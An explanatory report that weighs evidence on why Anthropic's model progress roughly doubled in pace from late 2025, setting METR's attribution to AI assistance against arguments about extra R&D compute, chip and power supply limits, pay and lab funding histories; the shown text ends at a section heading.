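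## The dispute over why Anthropic's research sped up in 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025, Anthropic appears to have been improving its models about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. Over the same period, it was buying far more compute, and its researchers were handing much of their work to its model, Claude. The speed-up could have come from the extra spending, from AI assistance, or from researchers who needed more compute because AI had made them more productive.

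### What METR could see

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

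The team saw much more internal data than outsiders usually do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of that data, which includes training compute in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and measures of pretraining (the first stage of training, mostly on text) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error on scored tasks). The team also had staffing data and employee surveys, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the team couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

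Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main points. But METR writes that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain.

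### How much faster Anthropic became

METR's public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures that Bot Mutiny reports.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
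| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

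The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. According to Mowshowitz, including them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commentator on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026) tested a version of that idea by redrawing METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview. That model was the first in a larger family than Anthropic's earlier ones. The trend after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. A jump could therefore explain part of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

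Anthropic's own estimates also provide some evidence. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. These figures make a large speed-up more believable, but the cause could still be something other than AI.

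### OpenAI sped up a year earlier

The best score across all companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with labs' heavier use of reinforcement learning.

After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist broke Epoch's index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of comments begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too. Anthropic's change shows up in Epoch's ordinary index, without any of the company's internal data. So the index does show a similar change at another lab, but at a different time, and the industry as a whole hasn't doubled its pace twice.

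nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, which suggests that a lab can double its pace without much help from AI. This would also fit METR's lower figure of 1.4, because a baseline that includes OpenAI already contains one acceleration.

nostalgebraist's explanation is a serious alternative to METR's, but METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist didn't, and still attributed most of the speedup to AI. A change of training method should make progress faster once, while AI assistance should keep making it faster as the models improve. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, which would favour METR's explanation.

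The scores are too noisy to settle the dispute. On Epoch AI's index, the confidence interval for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is almost nine points wide, which is more than the roughly seven points a model gains from tripling its training compute.

Faster progress on benchmarks might not extend to all kinds of work, either. In another analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. AECI consists of well-specified tasks, so reinforcement learning could have raised Anthropic's AECI scores by more than it improved the models in general.

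### Why METR credits AI

METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's research now moves at twice its old pace, it would move at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The 80% estimate applies only to October 2026, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In informal polls, some staff put their speed-up from AI as high as 12-fold, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes brought up hiring, with one considering it the most important cause and the other ranking it in the top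 two. Another researcher preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic removed the description of it.

Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that most of METR's positive reasons for crediting AI are also missing from the public version. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed material.

The public version rules out one alternative, because METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, or at least not in a way that explains the acceleration. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, it would have contributed about as much each year as before, so something else must have changed. dprkay isn't sure whether METR's statement also rules out a single unusually large training run for Mythos Preview.

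If training compute didn't cause the acceleration, the rate of software progress must have more than doubled. For example, if software and training compute had each supplied half of the old rate of improvement, and training compute kept growing as before, the rate of software progress would have to triple to double the total. Cotra puts the likely increase at 2.5 to 3 times but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

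Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, and compute for experiments stays fixed, AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to speed up software progress two- or threefold. Cotra thinks they may now need to be about ten times as productive, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

A small trial supports the view that newer models help researchers much more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them to speed up a program that adapts an AI model to new data. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial doesn't measure the total benefit of using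 it. Speeding up a program is also easier to score than most research.

### Compute that a lab buys because of AI

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), Tadepalli argued that METR had given AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab also uses compute for experiments. If AI helps researchers come up with more ideas and code them, the lab has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them.

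Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents are elasticities, and their values are working assumptions that nobody has measured at Anthropic. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a fourfold acceleration of labour to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Hiring four times as many people would probably achieve less because of the parallelisation penalty.

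The table shows what happens when AI doubles the speed of labour, the lab doubles its R&D compute, or both.

| Labour | R&D compute | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 2^0.55 = 1.46 |
| Unchanged | Doubled | 2^0.45 = 1.37 |
| Doubled | Doubled | 1.46 × 1.37 = 2 |

These changes are relative to what the lab would otherwise have had. A lab whose compute was already growing fast needs that growth just to maintain its old pace as ideas get harder to find.

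The formula also shows why the lab might double its compute. When labour doubles, an additional chip contributes 1.46 times as much to research as before. More chips are now worth their price, so the lab buys them. Each purchase reduces how much the next chip contributes, and once compute has also doubled, an additional chip contributes the same amount as it did at the start. The lab stops buying at that point if the price of chips and the value of progress haven't changed.

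Because labour and compute grow by the same factor, Tadepalli attributes 55% of their joint effect to AI and 45% to compute. If that joint effect makes up 80% of the total acceleration, which is METR's figure, then AI accounts for 44% of the total, R&D compute for 36%, and everything else for 20%.

### The money and the price of chips

Tadepalli's argument holds only if a lab can increase its research budget. With a fixed budget and fixed salaries, Greenblatt's formula implies that a lab should keep splitting its money between staff and chips in the same proportions, even if AI makes the staff twice as productive. So investors or customers have to pay for the extra compute, or the lab has to use chips it was using for something else.

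Anthropic probably had the money. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. But the company may not have been able to get enough chips at a constant price. If it diverted chips from serving customers, for example, each additional batch would have cost it more income than the last.

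According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli accepts that the price of an additional chip probably rises as compute grows. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, that price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling in compute, a figure Greenblatt's formula confirms. Even then, AI would account for 80% of METR's 80%, or only 64% of the total acceleration.

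The exponent on labour matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of research spending. If that is right, the exponent should be nearer to 0.33 than 0.55. The table shows how AI's share changes with the exponent.

| Assumption | AI | Extra R&D compute | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guess | 80% | Not separated | 20% |
| Greenblatt's weights, constant price | 44% | 36% | 20% |
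| Greenblatt's weights, price up 2.5-fold per doubling | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Weight of one third on labour, constant price | 27% | 53% | 20% |

With a constant price, AI's share is below half whenever the exponent on labour is below 0.625, so Tadepalli's conclusion doesn't depend on Greenblatt's exact weights. But it assumes that Anthropic increased its R&D compute roughly in line with its researchers' productivity. That is a prediction about what a sensible lab would do, and Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would confirm it.

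If Anthropic did buy the compute, its researchers' productivity also needn't have risen as much as Cotra calculates. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to speed up labour 7.4-fold to triple software progress through labour alone, but only threefold if compute also tripled.

### Different questions about the same speed-up

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because they may be answering different questions. Suppose that AI doubled the speed of labour and that Anthropic doubled its R&D compute only because of this. Without AI, the lab wouldn't have bought the chips and its pace would have stayed the same, so in that sense AI caused the whole speed-up.

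But if AI had improved and the extra chips had been unavailable, the pace would have risen from 1 to only 1.46 instead of 2, a loss of more than half the increase. If the lab had bought the chips and AI hadn't improved, the pace would have been 1.37. The increase is 0.54 smaller without the chips and 0.63 smaller without the AI improvement. These losses add up to more than the whole increase of 1 because each input makes the other more useful, so percentages that sum to 100 can't show how much would have been lost without each one.

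If METR counted the compute that Anthropic bought because of AI as part of AI's effect, its 80% is compatible with Tadepalli's 44%. But METR may have included R&D compute in the remaining 20%, the share due to other factors. If so, Tadepalli's calculation subtracts that compute from AI's share twice.

Tadepalli argues that a large role for R&D compute strengthens the case for rules that restrict it. The cause also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute. Under that wording, it is unclear how to count compute that a lab buys because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers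 it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

AI assistance also uses compute. In Greenblatt's formula, a chip's output counts as labour when it runs a coding agent, and the chip counts as R&D compute when it runs an experiment. According to dprkay, a researcher at the 90th percentile at OpenAI was using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, though that figure is probably based on list prices, which are well above the company's own costs. A sudden cut in compute would therefore slow research by leaving less for both experiments and the agents that design them.

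### The figures that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is Anthropic's R&D compute for each month since early 2024, split among experiments, coding agents and final training runs. If compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's explanation is wrong, and AI must have made researchers much more productive. If it rose well above that trend, the added compute explains a large share of the speedup.

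Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making its models more capable and making them safer, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway. The check wouldn't have settled the dispute, but it would have partly shown how the company's use of compute was changing.

Researchers would also need to know when and why Anthropic made its decisions about compute to find out whether the money caused the progress or followed it. A request for more compute from a team with too many experiments to run would suggest that AI had created the need. A compute contract signed before Anthropic's researchers became more productive would suggest that the compute was coming anyway.

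Finally, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress would separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger training runs, which benchmark scores combine. If methods began to improve faster soon after a large delivery of chips, but before the coding agents improved, the chips would be the more likely cause.

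## How long money takes to become chips, data centres and researchers

Anthropic hasn't published the monthly R&D compute figures that could settle the dispute over its speed-up, but records of its total spending go back several years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

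Anthropic's spending on compute grew even faster in 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, $5.6 billion of it in the second quarter (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The first quarter therefore cost about $3.3 billion, and quarterly spending roughly tripled between the first quarter and the third. Few companies can build data centres that quickly. Anthropic rented much of the extra capacity at short notice and paid a premium for it, so its supply of chips probably grew less than its spending.

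Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending about $6 billion a year on compute in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year in mid-2025. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### Experiments, customers and staff

Only part of this money pays for research. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of Anthropic ($9.7 billion), MiniMax ($314 million) and Z.ai ($312 million).

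| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

Judging by Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs take less than a quarter of the R&D compute. The Anthropic column is the least reliable, because it comes from press reports of the company's projections.

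OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of the spending was for research and development, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). That figure presumably includes researchers' pay, so it isn't comparable with the first row of the table. In its *New AI Companies Data Hub*, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's cloud computing bill for the year to exceed $15 billion, which would be a little under half of its total spending.

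Serving customers takes up a growing share of compute, so the compute left for R&D grows more slowly than the total. It took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and the share is now probably about half, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. The second figure is a guess in a blog post written under a two-hour limit. If OpenAI's total compute tripled in each of two years while the share left for R&D fell from three quarters to a half, total compute would grow ninefold but R&D compute only sixfold, or about 2.4 times a year.

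Labs can limit the loss by scheduling training around customers' busiest hours. Anthropic does this to reduce costs, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and has also capped how much customers can use Claude during those hours.

### From renting chips to building power plants

How long a lab waits for more compute depends mainly on how much it wants. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates.

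| What the lab has to do | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent existing chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

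Cloud companies rent out hundreds of chips at a few days' notice. An order for tens of thousands takes months to negotiate and deliver. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors when it expanded a research cluster. A lab that wants hundreds of thousands of chips often needs a new building, and a site with about a million needs more than a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs about $38 billion up front per gigawatt. Its owner can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building a power plant, but large American plants have taken two to six years to build.

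Some projects are much faster or slower than these averages. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the first phase of its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 processors, in 122 days. Meta expects to finish its Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four or five years.

Epoch's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. This fits the two ends of the table, where a 10,000-fold increase in investment adds four to five years. But later in the same article, Epoch refers to eight months per tenfold increase and considers four months plausible.

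### A forecast of slower growth

Epoch concluded from these lead times that labs' compute would soon grow more slowly. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they would lose a fortune if the returns disappointed. They prefer to expand in stages and check the returns after each one. As the stages get bigger, they take longer to build, so investors wait longer for the evidence they need before paying for the next one. At its growth rate at the time, 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch forecast that it would take until about 2035.

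So far OpenAI's spending has accelerated instead, from 2.2-fold growth to about threefold. One reason is that the largest labs could take over compute that others were using. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A lab can rent chips that someone else ordered two years ago, so it can add compute much faster than the industry as a whole can.

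Lenders also committed money before seeing the returns. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, and lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply.

The forecast may still prove right. It was mostly about the years around 2030, and some of the extra spending in 2026 went to higher prices. The world's supply of AI computing capacity is also growing more slowly than the leading labs' budgets. It grew 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's latest count, less than the 3.3-fold that Cunningham and colleagues use.

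By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of that year. If its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will spend about $100 billion on compute in the four quarters after September 2026. EconoTimes reports $70.7 billion of commitments for those quarters, which would cover roughly 70% of that spending even if they were all for compute. Anthropic would have to spend the rest through new deals or contracts that it can cancel.

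Long contracts could also help economists tell whether money caused progress or followed it, especially if a late electrical transformer or a construction problem delayed some deliveries but not others. Chips rented at short notice are less useful for this, because labs often rent them in response to a successful model. Economists would need the promised and actual delivery dates, which labs rarely publish.

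### Shortages of memory, packaging and power

An AI processor combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the dies busy. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were packaging and memory, not logic dies. Memory accounted for 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024, and Epoch AI now puts its share at 63%.

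Logic chips may soon become the tighter limit. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* treats the threefold annual growth in compute as the product of better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and factories switching from other devices to AI chips (1.8 times). The switching can't continue for long, because AI's share of production on TSMC's 3-nanometre process is due to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Without switching, compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. New factories can't easily make up the difference, because the machines that print the finest circuits will be scarce until at least 2030. Growth could then slow as Epoch forecast, even if investors were willing to pay for more.

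Finished chips also need electricity. Utilities often have to strengthen power lines and substations before they can connect a site that uses as much power as a city, and many data centres face long waits. Developers can save some time by applying for permits before they have raised the money.

The scarcest input limits how much of the others can be used. If manufacturers have enough memory for a million processors, funding for two million will mostly raise the price of memory.

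### How fixed supply raises prices

Economists measure how strongly supply responds to price with another elasticity, ε, the percentage increase in supply that follows a 1% rise in price. If every buyer's budget doubles and ε is constant, then

price rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+ε)), and quantity by a factor of 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

If total spending on chips doubles while supply is fixed (a price elasticity of supply, ε, of 0), the price doubles and the quantity stays the same. A single lab can still double its chips, but only by outbidding other buyers. With ε = 0.5, the price rises by 59% and the quantity by 26%. If manufacturers have a few years to build factories, ε might rise to 3, and the same doubling of spending would raise the price by only 19% and the quantity by 68%.

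The rental market shows signs of this shortage. At the time of the blog post, spot prices, which customers pay for chips without a long contract, were more than 40% above their February 2026 low. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, which is about $11 an hour for each chip, or roughly twice the spot price. The shortage probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because part of it pays for things that spot rentals don't offer, such as better security and a large block of chips in one place.

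In its amended prospectus, Anthropic attributes its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 partly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term compute made up about half of the company's compute spending that quarter. The prospectus doesn't give the size of the premium. If it was 50%, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and Anthropic paid $1.7 billion extra to avoid waiting.

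Anthropic wasn't short of money at the end of September, when it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its dedicated data centres open.

### Researchers' pay

Researchers can be harder to add than chips because they take years to train. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most US R&D spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. When the government spends more on research, much of the money therefore raises the wages of people who would have been doing research anyway.

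Goolsbee tested this with survey data on scientists' and engineers' pay. Government research spending raised pay significantly, particularly in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* found no such increase for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, so a general boom in engineers' pay is an unlikely explanation. But the government may have ordered more weapons in the same years, which would also have raised demand for defence specialists.

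Goolsbee concludes that, because of the higher wages, conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. An estimate that is 50% too high would credit a programme with 15 additional projects when the true number is 10. Companies that receive no public money also lose out. A computer manufacturer, for example, has to pay more to keep its electrical engineers, which leaves less for its own research.

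Staff costs are a smaller share of spending at AI labs, so a pay rise of the same size uses up less of the budget, but people with experience of training frontier models are probably even scarcer than physicists were. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, headcount has been growing twofold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. Compute spending is growing faster than headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic, so spending on compute per employee is rising by at least half every year. This may be because labs can't hire fast enough, or because they get more out of chips than out of extra staff, so these figures don't prove that researchers are scarce.

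There is little systematic data on AI researchers' pay in 2025 and 2026, but the largest labs can clearly afford to make high offers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any technology company on Forbes' list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

Some of the money also rewards existing staff rather than adding new ones. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $2.9 billion in all of 2025 on everything except compute, including pay. The programme may help Anthropic keep its staff, but it doesn't add researchers to the field.

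### What a doubled budget buys

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research, $7 billion on chips and $3 billion on staff. Its budget then doubles, and it splits the money in the same proportions. Its existing chip contracts have fixed prices, but additional chips cost 40% more, about the same as the rise in spot prices. Pay rises by half for everyone, because competitors can make offers to existing staff as well as new hires.

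| | Old budget | New budget | New purchases at old prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips under existing contracts | $7 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Additional chips | – | $7 billion | $5 billion |
| Staff | $3 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $20 billion | $16 billion |

The lab spends twice as much but gets only 1.6 times the research inputs. Of the extra $10 billion, $6 billion pays for more chips and people, $2 billion for the higher price of chips and $2 billion for higher pay. Three quarters of the money for higher pay goes to people who already worked there.

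The increase also depends on timing. If half the additional chips arrive a year late, the lab has only 1.35 times its old inputs in the meantime. Once the old contracts expire, it has to pay the new price for all its chips. Its $14 billion then buys what $10 billion used to, and total inputs fall to 1.4 times their original level.

Price rises like these affect any estimate of the elasticity of research. Suppose the lab's research gets 26% faster while its stock of chips and staff grows to 1.6 times its old level. The elasticity is about one third with respect to the budget, but about one half with respect to chips and staff. An investor deciding whether to put in another $10 billion needs the lower figure. The higher figure is a better guide to what would happen if the lab received the extra chips and staff at the old prices.

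## What AI companies did with sudden large investments

Several AI companies have received billions of dollars within a few months, and the scores of their later models give a rough measure of what the money bought. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, each scoring 174 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 a month earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

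The table below compares nine cases. Where Epoch AI's scores allow it, the gap is the time between a model's release and that of the first leading model to score at least as high. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this method makes gaps look too short. The scores are also uncertain by several points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of three points shifts a gap by two or three months.

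| Company | Money | Compute, and when it ran | First model at or near the frontier | Gap to the leader, before and after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft, July 2019 | 10,000 graphics processors, by May 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | Not measured | New for-profit arm |
| OpenAI, 2023 | About $10 billion from Microsoft, January 2023 | Microsoft data centres, over several years | GPT-4, March 2023 | Ahead before, and for a year after GPT-4 | ChatGPT became popular |
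| Anthropic, 2023–25 | $8 billion from Amazon, about $3 billion from Google | Rented Amazon and Google chips, in stages | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Behind GPT-4, then roughly level | Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Most of $141 billion, then $81.3 billion in November | Rented SpaceX chips, from May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3–4 months in November 2025, none a year later | AI did more of the research |
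| xAI | $12 billion in 2024 | Over 100,000 processors, from September 2024 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 3 months in July 2025, 8 months in April 2026 | Mergers with X and SpaceX |
| Meta | $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, June 2025 | Its own data centres, already large | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Well behind, then 4 months | New lab, leader and staff |
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion by August 2026 | Mostly undisclosed; Nvidia deal in July 2026 | None by late August 2026 | Unknown | A founder left for Meta |
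| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, July 2025 | Undisclosed | None; its first model trailed in July 2026 | Not measured | A third of the team left |
| DeepSeek | No loss of money, but a US chip ban from October 2022 | About 10,000 chips from before the ban, weaker ones later | R1, January 2025 | 7–8 months in December 2025, 8–9 months in April 2026 | Methods that save compute |

### Cloud companies invest in OpenAI and Anthropic

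Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 is the clearest case of funding coming before a breakthrough. Microsoft also built a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors for the company. Ten months after the deal, OpenAI published GPT-3, which was over 100 times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI probably couldn't have trained it so soon without Microsoft. But GPT-2's results had already suggested that larger language models would work better, which may be part of why Microsoft invested.

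Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI came after GPT-4 had been developed, though two months before its release. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, and Microsoft was already building it into its Bing search engine when it invested.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI's models kept improving after the 2023 investment, but its competitors had new money too. If every lab's funding jumps at once, research may speed up everywhere without changing any lab's rank.

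Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google promised $2 billion the following month. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, around the time GPT-4 lost its lead. Amazon had paid only $1.25 billion by then, so most of the money in these deals came too late for that model. Some of the money also went back to the investors. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so Amazon and Google are partly supplying compute when they invest.

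Anthropic's huge 2026 rounds look even more like a reward for success. In November 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August. Anthropic had closed the gap by 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 on the index and a model OpenAI released the same day scored 155.9. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. The chips it rented from SpaceX didn't start arriving until May and June, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). They may have helped Anthropic keep its position, but they arrived too late to help it catch up.

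### xAI caught up and then fell back

xAI is the best test of whether money can put a new company at the frontier, because it had no model at all when Elon Musk founded it in 2023. It raised $12 billion in 2024 and had the first part of its Colossus cluster in Memphis running by that September. Ten months later it released Grok 4, which scored 147.1 on the index, the same as OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

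xAI seems to have needed far more compute than OpenAI to reach a similar score. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would take a cluster of 100,000 of them over three months. Epoch estimates the total at 5 × 10^26 operations, 7.6 times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. If tripling training compute adds about seven points, as an earlier calculation from Epoch's data implied, Grok 4 should have scored about 13 points higher than GPT-5. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong to eliminate the difference in compute. xAI more likely used its chips to make up for weaker methods.

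xAI then stopped keeping up. In April 2026 Grok 4.3 scored 148.9, less than two points above Grok 4, while the best score had risen to 157.9. This wasn't for lack of money. The AI division's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were only $9.7 billion, though the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, since SpaceX was buying equipment that lasts for years and Anthropic was mostly renting.

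xAI does better on other measures. In March 2026 it ranked second, with 1,495 points to Anthropic's 1,503, on a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer (Stanford HAI, 2026). In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of agentic tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026), which relays a post by Musk. By then SpaceX had acquired the coding tool Cursor and used its data to train Grok 4.5, so better data may have helped xAI more than extra chips did.

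A competitor also gained from xAI's spending. Anthropic's contract to rent part of Colossus is worth $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI division's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, which includes revenue from Musk's social network, X. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out that the whole division took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone took in during the quarter before Musk bought it.

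### Meta replaced its team

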